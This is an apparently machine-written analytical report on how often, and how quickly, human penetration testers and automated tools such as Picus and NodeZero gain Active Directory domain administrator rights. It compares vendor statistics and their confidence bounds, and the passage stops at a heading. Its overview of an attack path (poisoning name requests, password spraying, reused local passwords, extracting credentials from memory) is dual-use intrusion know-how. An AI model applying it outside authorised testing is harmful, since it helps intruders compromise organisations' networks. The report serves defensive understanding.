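# How often and how fast internal penetration tests reach domain administrator

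## What is an internal penetration test, and why does it aim at domain administrator?

A penetration test is an attack commissioned by its target. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre defines it in *CHECK penetration testing* as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". In an internal penetration test, the testers start inside the client's network with roughly the access that an employee, a visitor or a successful intruder would have, and try to find out how far someone in that position could get. On a Windows network, their final target is usually an account called domain administrator. Several security firms publish yearly figures on how often their testers reach it, how long they need and how many steps they take.

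### Active Directory and the people who run it

Most companies control who may log in where with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts, computers and permissions of a Windows network. Its central database, the directory, has an entry for every user, computer, printer and shared resource, as Microsoft's *Active Directory Domain Services Overview* explains. A domain is a group of accounts and computers that administrators manage together. Servers called domain controllers each hold a complete copy of their domain's directory and check employees' passwords when they log in.

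Every Windows computer also has a local administrators group, whose members can do almost anything on that machine. When a computer joins a domain, the domain's central administrators group, Domain Admins, is added to that local group by default. A single Domain Admins account therefore has full power over every laptop and server in the domain, and it has the same power over the domain controllers. Microsoft's *Appendix B*, a reference guide to privileged accounts, describes these administrators as "all-powerful within their domains". Microsoft notes that they can also change the membership of all the domain's other administrative groups, so anyone who controls one such account can create more.

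An attacker can also control a domain through groups other than Domain Admins. Each domain has a built-in Administrators group, and a forest, which is a set of linked domains, has an Enterprise Admins group with authority over all of them. A member of any of these groups can manipulate the directory to get into the others, sometimes trivially, so Microsoft advises treating them as equivalent. "Full domain control" therefore means having domain administrator rights or their equivalent, however the attacker got them.

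Domain administrator access lets an intruder use email, file servers and critical business applications at will, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In principle the access doesn't cover machines that never joined the domain, but it often extends to a company's cloud services, because many companies link their cloud logins to Active Directory. Removing a determined intruder can require resetting every user's password or rebuilding Active Directory from scratch.

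According to the same guidance, the system is easy to attack because its default settings are permissive, it still supports old protocols, and every ordinary user can read enough of the directory to look for weaknesses. The permissions are also so complicated that few organisations fully understand them, and intruders sometimes end up knowing a company's directory better than its own staff do. For example, a help-desk group may have the right to reset the password of someone who administers an important server, and nobody has noticed that an intruder could use any account in that group to reach the server.

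These weaknesses recur from company to company. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, cite industry studies finding that over 90% of the Global Fortune 1000 use Active Directory as their main login system. They call this a monoculture, in which a tester who has seen a bad configuration at one client will recognise it at the next.

### From contract to report

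The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a standard text from the US standards institute NIST, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, before anyone touches the network, the client and the testers agree on the goals and rules, including which systems are in scope, and management gives written approval. The testers then alternate between discovery and attack, because each time they gain new access, they can see parts of the network that were hidden before.

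The contract also sets the foothold, which is the access the testers start with. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed twelve professional testers, mostly in Central Europe, and found three usual levels. Testers may start with only a network connection, such as a socket in a meeting room. They may instead have an ordinary user's account, or administrator rights on one machine. A tester can work up from one level to the next, or the client can grant the higher level at the start to save time.

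Internal penetration tests are based on the assumption that an attacker will get into the network sooner or later, through a phishing email or a stolen laptop. The client therefore skips that step and pays to learn what would happen next. This reasoning is called "assumed breach", and *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) uses the phrase as a synonym for an internal network test.

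Testers work on the company's live network while employees are using it, so they cannot use every technique a criminal might. Some attacks crash machines, and NIST advises clients to decide beforehand how much disruption they will accept. The Russian security firm Positive Technologies reports in *Internal pentests results* (2020) that its testers rarely attack certain helper protocols, although these are often insecure, because doing so could interrupt the client's business.

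Testers also have limited time, while real intruders can take as long as they like. Practitioners interviewed by Happe and Cito said that an internal test typically occupies one or two people for seven to ten days. The 2020 edition of *Under the Hoodie*, a report by the American firm Rapid7, describes contracts of all types running from about 35 to 150 hours, whereas in earlier years nearly all of them ran for 80.

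Some clients tell their IT staff about the test, while others keep it secret to see whether anyone notices. Rapid7 explains that testers can usually continue even if someone notices them, because stealth is not really the purpose of the test. This gives them a large advantage over real intruders, whom defenders may shut out soon after detecting them.

The testers normally aim for the highest level of privilege they can reach, which on an Active Directory network is domain administrator. Some clients add other goals, such as showing whether an intruder could get into the payment system. The test continues after the testers reach domain administrator. Two interviewees told Happe and Cito that they often have those credentials in the first phase of the work. They note this and keep looking for other ways in until the agreed time is up, because the client is paying for a list of things to fix.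 The final report describes the weaknesses, shows how the testers combined them and recommends fixes.

### What it is not

Three other services have similar names but produce quite different numbers. An external test starts on the internet and, according to Positive Technologies, aims by default to get into the internal network, so it ends roughly where an internal test begins.

A vulnerability scan is mostly automated. The scanner checks a large number of machines against a catalogue of known flaws and produces a list of matches, which according to NIST contains many false alarms. Scanners commonly do not follow up on what they find. Happe and Cito point out that a scanner that comes across a password in a text file will not try it anywhere else. A human tester would do so at once, and much of an internal test consists of following up on such finds.

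In a red-team exercise, the attackers have a mission, such as reaching a particular source code repository, and they hide from the defenders throughout. A typical exercise involves three or four people and lasts thirty days or more, according to Happe and Cito. Red teams often start from outside, by deceiving employees. Domain administrator is only a means to complete the mission, so they skip it if they can reach the repository without it. Rapid7 likens an ordinary network test to a 150-point car inspection and a red-team exercise to a crash test.

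### One path through a network

Suppose that a client gives a tester a network socket in a meeting room and nothing else. That is the foothold.

The tester needs an account, and there are two common ways to get one. When a Windows computer cannot find a server by name, it may send a request to the other machines on the local network and accept the first reply. If that reply comes from the tester's laptop, the computer tries to log in to it and sends a scrambled form of its user's password. The tester can then scramble candidate passwords offline until one matches. The other way is to try one very common password on every account in the company. Rapid7 gives "Summer2020!" as an example of what people choose when a policy requires at least eight characters, digits, punctuation and a change every 90 days.

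The tester now has the same access as an ordinary employee and can read shared folders and much of the directory. Next, the tester looks for a machine on which this password, or another one found along the way, gives administrator rights. Password reuse makes this easier. If the IT department set up all its computers with the same local administrator password, anyone who learns it on one machine can use it on the rest. Moving from one machine or account to another like this is called lateral movement.

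Windows keeps the credentials of people who have logged in to a machine in its memory, and a local administrator can often extract them. So the tester goes from computer to computer collecting credentials. Most belong to ordinary staff, but the tester may eventually find those of a domain administrator who logged in to one of the machines, perhaps to repair something. Microsoft says that well-run organisations should need domain administrator accounts only in emergencies or for certain domain-wide changes, but concedes that reaching that point takes a lot of time.

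With the administrator's credentials, the tester controls the domain and can log in to a domain controller to copy the directory, including the scrambled passwords of everyone in the company.

Rapid7's *This One Time on a Pen Test* (2020) recounts a very similar case. On a standard internal test, a consultant captured credentials from network traffic and relayed them to a server, gaining a local administrator account. The client had not set up Microsoft's tool for giving each machine its own local password, so the account worked on essentially all the internal servers and workstations. The consultant quickly found a domain administrator and took the directory database.

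This path relies on bad passwords, old settings and careless habits, not on a secret flaw in Microsoft's software. One of the testers interviewed by Happe and Cito said that nobody hunts for unknown vulnerabilities during an Active Directory assignment. Much of the activity resembles an administrator's normal work. Ordinary housekeeping can therefore block this path. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends, among other things, that the most powerful accounts never expose their credentials on lower-ranking machines. If the company in the example had followed that advice, the repaired computer's memory would have held nothing useful.

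The chain of actions from foothold to goal is an attack path, which Positive Technologies calls a vector. A step is any action in the path that yields data or privileges needed for the next. The number of steps still depends on how actions are grouped. The path above has four steps if capturing a password and working it out count as one action, and five if they count separately. Neither count includes any extra machines the tester had to search.

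### From client reports to yearly figures

Reports on individual clients are confidential, so to publish anything, a vendor has to review a year's work, pick the projects it can use, record the same few facts about each, and release only the totals.

Positive Technologies uses projects whose clients have agreed to the statistical use of their data, and its rules for choosing among them have changed over the years. For 2018 it used 33 projects, leaving out tests of very small systems as statistical noise. Those 33 included external as well as internal tests, so the figures may cover fewer than 33 internal networks. For 2019 it used 23 internal tests, choosing "only the most informative projects". It does not explain what made a project informative, and it may have considered tests in which the testers made no progress less informative. For 2023 it used 28 projects in which the client had not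 significantly restricted the testers.

Rapid7 instead surveys its own testers about their engagements. The 2020 edition of the survey covers 206 engagements from June 2019 to June 2020, but only about 27% of them, or some 55, were internal network tests. Figures from a single firm also reflect its clients, staff and standard contract. None of these collections is a random sample of company networks, and the vendors don't present them as one.

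This report uses three measures from such collections. The success rate is the share of tests, or of tested networks, in which the testers gained full domain control. The time to domain administrator is the time from the foothold to full domain control, not the length of the contract. The number of steps is the length of the attack path.

People usually test AI attackers on practice networks built for the purpose, but Happe and Cito report concerns that results from synthetic testbeds like these often fail to measure real-world impact. Human testers' results on live company networks provide a comparison for the practice networks and a rough idea of how much skill and time an automated attacker would need.

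## How often do human testers gain full control of the domain?

Positive Technologies, whose clients include many of Russia's largest companies, reported a 100% success rate for its internal tests in each of the years 2018, 2019, 2022 and 2023. The 2018 figure is from *Penetration testing of corporate information systems* (2019), and the 2022 figure is from *Results of penetration tests in 2022*.

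Rapid7's testers succeed less often. They gained complete administrative control in 67% of the 2017–18 tests where this was in scope, according to Dark Reading's *New Report Shows Pen Testers Usually Win*, a news article on the firm's annual survey. Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie 2019* gives 76% for the following survey period.

The newest figure comes from USSC, another Russian security firm. The news item *УЦСБ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that 94% of the firm's internal tests ended in a full takeover of the client's network.

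| Firm | Period | Sample | Denominator | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Technologies | 2018 | 33 projects, external and internal | Internal tests, number not given | 100% |
| Positive Technologies | 2019 | 23 internal tests | All 23 | 100% |
| Positive Technologies | July 2021 to June 2022 | 53 tests at 30 organisations | Internal tests, apparently 28 | 100% |
| Positive Technologies | 2023 | 28 projects, external and internal | Internal tests, apparently 16 or 26 | 100% |
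| Rapid7, in Dark Reading | September 2017 to June 2018 | 268 engagements of all kinds | Those with administrative control in scope, number not given | 67% |
| Rapid7 | September 2018 to May 2019 | 180 engagements of all kinds, about 65 of them mainly internal | Those in which testers pursued an internal compromise | 76% |
| Rapid7 | June 2019 to June 2020 | 206 engagements of all kinds, about 55 of them internal | Not available | No overall rate |
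| USSC, in Antipov | First half of 2026 | Not given | Internal tests, number not given | 94% |

The best-documented figures are old. Rapid7's figures cover tests up to June 2020, and Positive Technologies' end with 2023. USSC gives a recent figure but no sample size.

### Positive Technologies and its perfect record

The 2019 result is the most reliable of the four because Positive Technologies states how many internal tests it counted. Its testers took control of the domain at all 23 companies. At five of them (22%), they also gained administrator rights over the whole forest of linked domains.

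Positive Technologies reports a total of 33 projects for 2018 but doesn't say how many included an internal test. About a quarter of the clients bought both an external and an internal test, and the rest bought one or the other.

The figures for 2021–22 allow a better estimate. Positive Technologies counted 53 tests at 30 organisations. If no organisation had more than one test of each kind, at most 30 tests were external and at least 23 were internal. The firm also groups the organisations by the length of the shortest path to domain administrator (14%, 43%, 32% and 11%) and by the difficulty of the easiest path (57%, 36% and 7%). Each group must contain a whole number of organisations, and 28 is the only total up to 30 that produces all seven percentages.

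The same method is less conclusive for 2023. Positive Technologies reports three usable percentages for that year's internal tests. The easiest path was of low difficulty in 38% and of medium difficulty in 50%, and the testers rated the client's overall security as low in 81%. There could plausibly have been 16 tests (6, 8 and 13 out of 16) or 26 (10, 13 and 21 out of 26), the only totals up to 28 that fit all three percentages.

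"Full control" in these reports means the highest privileges in a domain, and a large company may have several domains. In 2023 the testers took control of 31 domains, including more than one at some companies. Positive Technologies doesn't say how many domains its testers failed to take, so a 100% success rate for companies may not hold for domains.

### How much a perfect score proves

Testers who succeed in all 23 of their tests could still fail on other networks. Their true success rate, p, is the share of tests in which they would succeed over a very large number of similar tests. If the tests are independent, the chance of succeeding in all n of them is pⁿ. Testers with a true rate of 95% would have a 31% chance of succeeding in all 23 tests, compared with 0.6% for testers with a true rate of 80%.

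Somewhere between those two values, a perfect score becomes too unlikely to put down to luck. By convention, statisticians often draw the line at a chance of 5%. The lowest true rate still compatible with the result is then the solution of

pⁿ = 0.05, which is p = 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 23 this gives 0.878, so the 2019 result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as about 88%. At that rate, testers would fail to gain full control at roughly one company in eight, and a sample of 23 would include no such company only about 5% of the time. The bound is one-sided because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

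The lower bound on the success rate is about 90% for the 28 apparent tests of 2021–22. For 2023 it is about 83% if there were 16 tests and 89% if there were 26. A quick approximation, that the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n after n successes and no failures, gives nearly the same results.

Together, the tests of 2019, 2021–22 and 2023 make at least 67 successes without a failure. That would raise the bound to about 96% if the tests were independent, but some clients come back. For both 2022 and 2023, for example, Positive Technologies mentions companies that had already been through several tests. If testers take over the same network in three different years, that counts as three successes but is little evidence about other companies' networks.

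All these bounds account only for chance variation in a random sample, but the tests are not a random sample. Positive Technologies cautions that its findings do not necessarily reflect the state of other companies.

### Rapid7's lower figures

Rapid7's 67% applies only to tests with administrative control in their scope, not to all 268 engagements in the sample, which include tests of websites and other internet-facing systems. Dark Reading doesn't give the number of tests the figure is based on, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The article also doesn't limit the figure to internal tests. If it includes some tests that began on the internet, the success rate for internal tests was probably higher.

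The same survey gives much higher percentages for lesser achievements. According to Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie 2018* (2018), a summary on the firm's own site, testers exploited at least one vulnerability in 84% of all engagements and in 96% of internal ones. They captured at least one working username and password in 53% of all engagements, and in 86% of those where they were already on the local network. Rapid7 adds that testers "don't quite always win", where winning means gaining administrative control. Treating the 96% as the success rate of internal tests would therefore overstate how often testers took control of the domain.

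The 2019 edition is clearer. Rapid7 surveyed 180 engagements, about 65 of which (36%) were mainly internal. When testers attempted an internal compromise, they gained domain administrator access or its equivalent about 76% of the time. If that rate is based on about 65 engagements, the two-sided 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 84%.

That range includes the previous year's 67%, so the rise to 76% is not evidence that networks became easier to attack. Rapid7 also wrote a new questionnaire between the two surveys, and the company considers 76% typical of its earlier results.

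There is no comparable rate for 2019–20. Rapid7 reports 31 internal compromises in which testers obtained both administrator rights and sensitive data. Dividing these by the total of about 55 internal tests would give a misleading rate of 56%, because the 31 come only from engagements whose testers answered the relevant questions, and they exclude any in which the tester became an administrator without recording sensitive data.

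### Why 67% and 100% can both be right

The two firms must have been measuring different things, testing different kinds of networks, or both, because luck is not a good explanation for the gap. If Positive Technologies' testers had a true success rate of 76%, their chance of gaining full control of all 23 networks in 2019 would have been about 1 in 550. With a rate of 67%, it would have been about 1 in 10,000.

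Part of the difference comes from how testers got onto the network. In about 88% of Rapid7's internal compromises, the client gave the tester a connection. In the rest, the tester had to get in first, for example by following an employee through a door or tricking someone into running a program. A failure at that stage would presumably count as a test without domain administrator access, although the tester never got to attack the domain. This can't account for the whole gap, because even if every attempt to get in had failed, the success rate among the remaining tests would have been only about 86%.

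Positive Technologies sometimes handles such cases in the opposite way. In the conclusion to its report on 2023, the firm says that its testers took full control in all organisations "where access to the internal network was gained", a count that excludes any company that kept them out. PT SWARM, the firm's testing department, says in an undated claim on its website that in external tests its experts breach the perimeter at 90% of clients, and then gain the highest domain privileges at every client they breach. By that account, the success rate is 100% of the clients breached, or 90% of all clients tested externally.

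The starting point can matter even more in a small sample. In 2018, Positive Technologies also tested the Wi-Fi of eight clients. The testers got from the Wi-Fi into the internal network at five and gained the highest domain privileges at four. That is 50% of the clients tested, but 80% of the five whose internal networks they reached. The firm's ordinary internal tests that year had a 100% success rate.

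Tests also differ in their goals and restrictions. Positive Technologies' main objective in an internal test is to obtain the highest privileges, and for 2021–22 the firm counted only tests in which the client had set no significant limits. Rapid7's 76% includes engagements that did not have domain administrator as a stated goal. A tester hired to see whether an intruder could reach medical records might find them without trying to take over the domain, and that test would count as one without domain administrator access. Clients can also close off possible paths by excluding systems from a test. Tod Beardsley, then Rapid7's research director, told Dark Reading that clients are tempted to exclude the systems where testers would find their "dirty laundry".

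However, Rapid7's 67% for 2017–18, the lower of its two figures, already excludes tests in which administrative control was out of scope. So a difference in stated goals is probably not the main reason Rapid7's results are lower. A client can put the domain in scope and still forbid the tester to touch the servers that would make it easy to gain control of it.

The figures for confidential data show how much such percentages depend on what testers set out to demonstrate. Rapid7's testers collected sensitive information in 87% of cases, more often than they became domain administrators, and the firm explains that it is very hard to keep data secret from someone with those rights. In 2021–22, Positive Technologies' testers controlled the domain at every company but accessed confidential information at only 68%. They probably had no instructions to open confidential files at the other companies,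 since those companies are unlikely to have found a way to protect their files from domain administrators.

Results also depend on the clients. The two firms' results differ far more for external tests than for internal ones. Positive Technologies got from the internet into the internal network at 92% of companies in 2018, while Rapid7 did so in about 21% of external engagements in 2018–19. Rapid7's main explanation is that its clients had moved many of their public systems to outside hosting companies. More than 70% of the web applications it tested ran outside the client's own data centre, and a tester who breaks into a rented server often finds no route to the office network.

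This suggests that the two groups of companies had built their networks differently, at least at the edge, but it doesn't prove that American internal networks were harder to attack than Russian ones. The two testing firms' clients also differed in size. Of the organisations tested by Positive Technologies, 57% in 2021–22 and 39% in 2023 ranked among Russia's 600 largest companies, while Rapid7's 2018 sample covered a wide range of sizes and industries. A larger network gives a tester more machines and accounts to try, but a larger company can also afford more security staff. Nobody can separate the effects of country, size, contract and testers' skill using only the published totals.

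For a large company that lets experienced testers work without serious restrictions, a true success rate of around 90% or more fits the evidence best. Rapid7's figures are a better guide to a mixed group of clients with their own goals and limits, and those testers gained full control of the domain about three times in four in 2018–19. A company in either group could not safely assume that it would be among the minority where testers fail.

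### Figures from 2025 and 2026

USSC's 94% is close to the Positive Technologies results and shows that full takeovers remained common in 2026, at least among USSC's clients. The figure comes from a broad report on threats in the first half of the year, and Antipov gives neither the number of tests nor a definition of "full takeover". The smallest sample that could produce 94% is 16 tests with 15 successes, in which case the true rate could be as low as about 74% by the same one-sided 95% standard as before. With a hundred or more tests, that lower bound would be much closer to 94%.

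The weaknesses USSC's testers found were familiar. They still came across weak passwords on critical servers, readable credentials on workstations and in shared folders, and outdated software with flaws that had long been public. They also found mistakes in the setup of Active Directory's certificate service, which issues digital identity documents to users and machines.

Black Hills Information Security's *Why You Got Hacked* (2025) has a far larger recent sample but gives no success rate, because the American firm counted the weaknesses in its reports and not the domains its testers took over. The firm reviewed 853 tests from the 15 months to September 2025. Of these, 200 were internal tests and another 112 were "assumed compromise" tests, in which the client gives the tester a domain account at the start.

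Some of those weaknesses, though, lead almost directly to full control of the domain. The most frequent critical finding, in 52 reports, was a badly configured certificate service, which the firm says can give an attacker privileged access within minutes. The firm says it ran roughly 350 tests that were either internal or started with a domain account. If all 52 findings came from these tests, about 15% of the networks had this weakness. That figure doesn't estimate how often the testers gained full control, since they had many other ways to do so.

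Black Hills Information Security was also surprised to find that the results differed little from its reviews of late 2022 and late 2023. The firm acknowledges that its method may be biased, but the similarity is a reason not to dismiss older success rates as outdated. If the common weaknesses have hardly changed since 2022, there is no obvious reason for testers to fail much more often now.

Two other percentages from 2026 are not in the table because they don't measure how often human testers gain full control of the domain. CNews' *Более 90% компаний подвержены риску успешного проникновения в периметр* (2026), an article on a Russian technology news site, reports that over 90% of companies are at risk of a break-in through the perimeter, based on a study by the security firm BI.ZONE covering July 2025 to July 2026. An internal test would begin after such a break-in. In October, Positive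 Technologies published a figure of 60%, well below its usual 100%. According to CNews' *Positive Technologies* (2026), this is the share of companies in which trials of automated testing, rather than the firm's human testers, captured systems or reached important data.

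## How often do automated testing products gain it?

Automated testing products gain domain administrator rights less often than human testers do, at least in the figures their vendors publish. The clearest come from the security firm Picus, whose product gained these rights in 24% of tests in the first half of 2024, and at least once in 40% of the networks where customers ran it. A year later the two figures were apparently 19% and 22%. Rapid7's human testers succeeded about 76% of the time in 2018–19, and Antipov reported that USSC's succeeded in 94% of internal tests in early 2026.

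Customers often run these products repeatedly on networks they have already repaired, and the vendors count their results differently from the firms that sell human tests. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the software is only a third or half as capable as a person.

### How the software attacks a network

The customer decides which systems the software may touch and where in the network it will start. The software maps the machines and accounts it can see, then tries known weaknesses and any passwords it has found. If one of these works, it maps the network again with its new access. *Picus launches autonomous penetration testing with controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes how Picus's newest product links its successful actions into attack paths, which can end in a domain takeover. The customer receives a log of every action and evidence of what the software reached.

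A typical path in Picus Security's *Blue Report 2024* resembles the human tester's path that started at the meeting-room socket. It begins with an ordinary user's scrambled password and ends when the product creates a new domain administrator account.

NodeZero, a rival product from the American firm Horizon3.ai, can test tens of thousands of machines in a single run, according to *The State of Cybersecurity in 2025* (2025), the firm's report on its 2024 tests. Customers can give it an ordinary user's account or let it start without one.

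These products run on live systems, so they need limits. Picus's customers approve the scope and techniques before each test and choose one of three operating levels (Cautious, Standard or Elevated). Fixed rules block destructive actions whatever the software finds, and the customer can stop the test at any time with a kill switch.

Picus customers can choose between a library of pre-tested techniques and a mode in which AI agents run the whole attack. The AI mode was still in early access in November 2026, so Picus's figures from 2024 and 2025 don't cover it.

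Breach and attack simulation is a different product, although many of the same companies sell it. It runs individual attack techniques and checks whether the customer's defences block them, log them or raise an alarm. It can test a late stage of an attack even if the defences would have stopped an earlier one. Picus Security (2025) noted in an announcement that the research firm Gartner had combined three market categories, attack simulation, automated penetration testing and red-team tools, into one. Vendors' reports can therefore contain results of more than one kind.

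Picus's yearly Blue Reports draw mostly on simulations (136 million in the 2024 edition) and give automated penetration tests only a short chapter. A simulation result can't be converted into a rate of domain takeovers. In the 2026 edition, defences blocked 37% of the actions that simulated attackers tried after logging in to the network, so 63% got through. If an attack path needed four such actions, each with an independent 63% chance of success, it would succeed about 16% of the time. The chance would be much higher if the attacker could try several paths, and lower if the path included a well-guarded step.

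### What Picus's percentages measure

In Picus's 2024 figures, the product gained domain administrator rights in 24% of automated tests, and did so at least once in 40% of tested environments. Picus uses "environment" to mean a customer's network, and treats 40% of environments as 40% of organisations.

If a company tests its network five times and the product takes over the domain once, that adds one success and four failures to the first figure. In the second, the company counts once, as a success. The second figure is more comparable to the success rates of human testers, because a human test also produces one result per company, however many of the tester's attempts fail during the week.

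The 40% in the headline of Picus Security's press release, *40% of Environments are Vulnerable to Full Take Over* (2024), is best read as a minimum. The product failed in the other 60% of environments, but a better attacker might have found a path to domain administrator in some of them.

The 2025 figures are less certain because press accounts describe them inconsistently. SiliconANGLE's *Nearly half of enterprises tested had passwords cracked in Picus Security report* (2025) reports that "domain administrator compromises" fell from 24% to 19% and "access to domain admin accounts" fell from 40% to 22%, though the two phrases mean almost the same thing. *Half of All Enterprise Passwords Vulnerable to Cracking* (Quinn, 2025) reports that 19% of simulations led to full domain administrator compromise and "another 22%" to administrator access.

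Quinn's version can't be right, because 19% of the 160 million simulations would be about 30 million domain takeovers. Adding the two percentages would also be a mistake if they have different denominators. The earlier values in SiliconANGLE's account, 24% and 40%, are exactly the two that Picus defined in 2024, so the product most likely took over the domain in 19% of tests and 22% of environments in the first half of 2025. This is an inference, and the Picus Security (2025) press release for that edition doesn't give the domain administrator figures.

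If that reading is correct, the two figures also moved much closer together. Assuming every customer ran the same number of tests, in 2024 the product would have succeeded in 60% of its tests on the networks it could take over at all (24 divided by 40), and in 2025 it would have succeeded in 86%. The gap could also have narrowed because customers ran fewer tests each, since the two figures would be identical if every customer tested once.

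Picus doesn't give the number of environments behind the 2024 percentage, which makes the fall from 40% to 22% hard to judge. With 50 environments in each year, the fall would be barely distinguishable from chance. With several hundred, it would be clear evidence of a change, though the change might be in who Picus's customers are rather than in their defences.

The 2026 edition of the Picus Blue Report came out in August and covers 338 million simulations. Neither *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) nor *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a domain administrator rate from it. Positive Technologies published a figure of 60% in October, but that can't be used instead because it counts more than domain takeovers.

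### Horizon3.ai's 765,000 critical impacts

Domain compromises make up a small share of the successes Horizon3.ai reports, although its figures look far more impressive than Picus's. Its customers ran over 50,000 NodeZero tests in 2024, which produced nearly 765,000 "critical impacts", the firm's term for the effects of a successful attack, described in business terms. These included 415,315 single compromised machines, 174,499 exposures of sensitive data and 3,293 domain compromises (0.4% of the total).

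The total can't be turned into a success rate because one test can produce any number of impacts. The average was about 15, but the first test at one supplier of aerospace and defence materials produced 477. A few badly defended networks could account for much of the 765,000. Horizon3.ai also writes that organisations report a nearly 100% chance of finding critical vulnerabilities, exploitable weaknesses and data at risk on the first run, but none of these is a domain takeover.

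The 3,293 domain compromises in 50,000 tests work out to 6.6 for every 100 tests, but many of those tests could not have reached the domain. In January 2025, the only month for which *The State of Cybersecurity in 2025* breaks down customers' activity, 57% of the runs were internal tests. Most of the others examined systems facing the internet, listed the customer's machines or checked passwords. If the mix was the same throughout 2024, there were about 28,600 internal tests and about 11.5 domain compromises for every 100 of them. The share of internal tests that compromised a domain was probably a little lower, since one test can compromise several domains.

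We can't compare this with human testers' results without knowing the share of networks that NodeZero took over, and Horizon3.ai doesn't publish the number of distinct networks. If there were 5,000, the published totals would fit a share of 66% if every domain compromise happened on a different network, or 6% if NodeZero took over the same 300 networks about eleven times each.

More than 5,200 organisations relied on NodeZero by March 2026, according to *Horizon3.ai’s NodeZero®, the World’s Most Experienced AI Hacker, Drives 102% ARR Growth* (2026), a company press release. This figure doesn't settle the matter, because it dates from more than a year after the last of these tests and one organisation may have several networks.

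Horizon3.ai published another report in April 2026. Its announcement, *Horizon3.ai Research Reveals Growing Divide Between Security Leaders and Practitioners* (2026), gives survey answers about what companies believe and do, so they can't update the 2024 totals. For example, 97% of security chiefs were confident that their software would detect an attacker's behaviour on their machines, but only 12% had tested this in the previous three months.

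| Product | Period | Domain takeovers | Counted out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picus, in Picus Security | January to June 2024 | 24% | Automated tests, number not given |
| Picus, in Picus Security | January to June 2024 | 40% | Environments, number not given |
| Picus, in SiliconANGLE | January to June 2025 | 19% | Probably automated tests |
| Picus, in SiliconANGLE | January to June 2025 | 22% | Probably environments |
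| NodeZero, in *The State of Cybersecurity in 2025* | 2024 | 3,293 | Over 50,000 tests of all kinds, number of networks not given |

### Why the rates are lower than those of human testers

Repeat testing is the best-supported explanation, and it could account for NodeZero's low rate by itself. A company typically pays for a human test once a year or less. In Horizon3.ai's survey of nearly 800 security chiefs and IT staff, only 26% of organisations ran penetration tests more than once a year. NodeZero's customers can run as many tests as they like, and the median interval between tests was six days. Between tests, they fix what the software found. In 2024, NodeZero extracted stored credentials from machines in 28,866 cases, and later tests confirmed that customers had fixed 95% of them.

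At the aerospace supplier, for example, NodeZero took over a domain in its first internal test, in May 2024, without having been given an account. The company then repaired the weaknesses. In the follow-up test, the number of compromised machines fell from 84 to 13 and the number of critical impacts from 477 to 56, and Horizon3.ai mentions no second takeover. If there was none, the success rate at this company was 100% after one test and 50% after two. It would be 10% after ten tests in total if no other test led to a takeover.

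If NodeZero matched Rapid7's testers and gained domain administrator on 76% of networks in the first test, but never succeeded again after the repairs, its success rate per test would fall to 11.5% once customers had run an average of about seven internal tests per network. A customer who tests every week reaches that number in less than two months. NodeZero may be much weaker than Rapid7's testers, but its low rate per test is not evidence that it is.

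Repeat testing also explains why Picus's rate per test is lower than its rate per environment. It can't easily explain why the rate per environment was only 40%, since one success in six months was enough for a network to count. The exception would be networks that customers had repaired before January 2024. Earlier repairs may also explain some of the fall to 22% in 2025. TechRound (2025) attributes the improvement partly to customers' use of earlier test results and partly to better network segmentation, the division of a network into zones so that an intruder can't move freely between them.

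Another possible explanation is that companies that buy these products have better defences than those that hire human testers. The evidence for this is mixed. Horizon3.ai's customers test unusually often, 40% of them at least weekly, which suggests that they take security seriously. But Picus Security reports that its product cracked at least one scrambled password in 46% of environments in 2025, up from 25% the year before. Customers with passwords that weak can't have been well defended in every respect, though they may still have limited what an intruder could do with an ordinary user's password.

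A narrow scope clearly lowers NodeZero's raw figure of 6.6 takeovers per 100 tests, because many of the tests weren't internal. It may lower the internal rate too. Moravian University, one of Horizon3.ai's customers, runs one scenario with full access from the middle of the network and three from the positions of different groups of users. A test from a restricted position could fail on a network where a test from the middle would succeed. Picus doesn't report how tightly its customers restrict their tests, but the 2024 version of its product did at least search specifically for the shortest path to domain administrator. The foothold doesn't explain Picus's low rate either, because its figures, like those for most human internal tests, assume that the attacker already has access to the network.

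Little evidence suggests that the software fails because it runs out of time. NodeZero took 14 hours on average to reach a critical impact, which is often less than a domain takeover, and it runs overnight. Horizon3.ai estimates that a manual test of a network with fewer than 500 machines takes five to ten days. A shorter automated test doesn't necessarily involve fewer attempts, although customers who stop a run early would lower the success rate.

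The ban on destructive actions probably matters little, because human testers work under similar restrictions and still usually take over the domain. Picus also told Lagonsin's publication that even the Cautious level can reveal a complete attack path. But that is a vendor's description of a newer product, and Picus hasn't broken down its success rates by operating level.

A limited range of techniques seems the most likely reason for the part of Picus's gap that repeat testing can't explain. A product with a fixed library of techniques can use only those its makers have included. In 2024, NodeZero exploited 229 known software flaws almost 100,000 times, repeating the same attacks in many places. The technology chief of one company that uses it said it takes repetitive work off his human testers and lets them concentrate on more complex problems. Horizon3.ai, however, says NodeZero consistently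 finds dozens of attack paths that traditional tests often miss. Both claims could be true, because finding many standard paths on one network doesn't help on a network where only an unusual one exists.

Security software may put automated products with few attack methods at a greater disadvantage. Underhill reports that in Picus's 2026 simulations, defences stopped about 90% of attempts to move to another machine by remotely starting a service on it, a common method, but only about 10% of quiet attempts to look around the network and collect data. Mitchell adds that simulated attackers could often find shared folders and gather credentials with little resistance. A human tester whose first method fails can read what the quiet search found and think of another way in, but a product with a fixed library of methods may have nothing left to try.

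This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither Picus nor Horizon3.ai reports what human testers achieved on the same networks. If a limited repertoire holds these products back, their success rate per network should rise once AI agents choose the actions.

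## How long does it take?

Positive Technologies' testers usually take three to five days to gain full control of a domain, though they once did it in ten minutes. Horizon3.ai's automated product, NodeZero, had a median time of 13 minutes in a US government programme and a record of 77 seconds. The two firms tested different kinds of networks, and NodeZero's median almost certainly leaves out the tests in which it failed, so these figures don't show that the software is hundreds of times faster than people.

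### Published times

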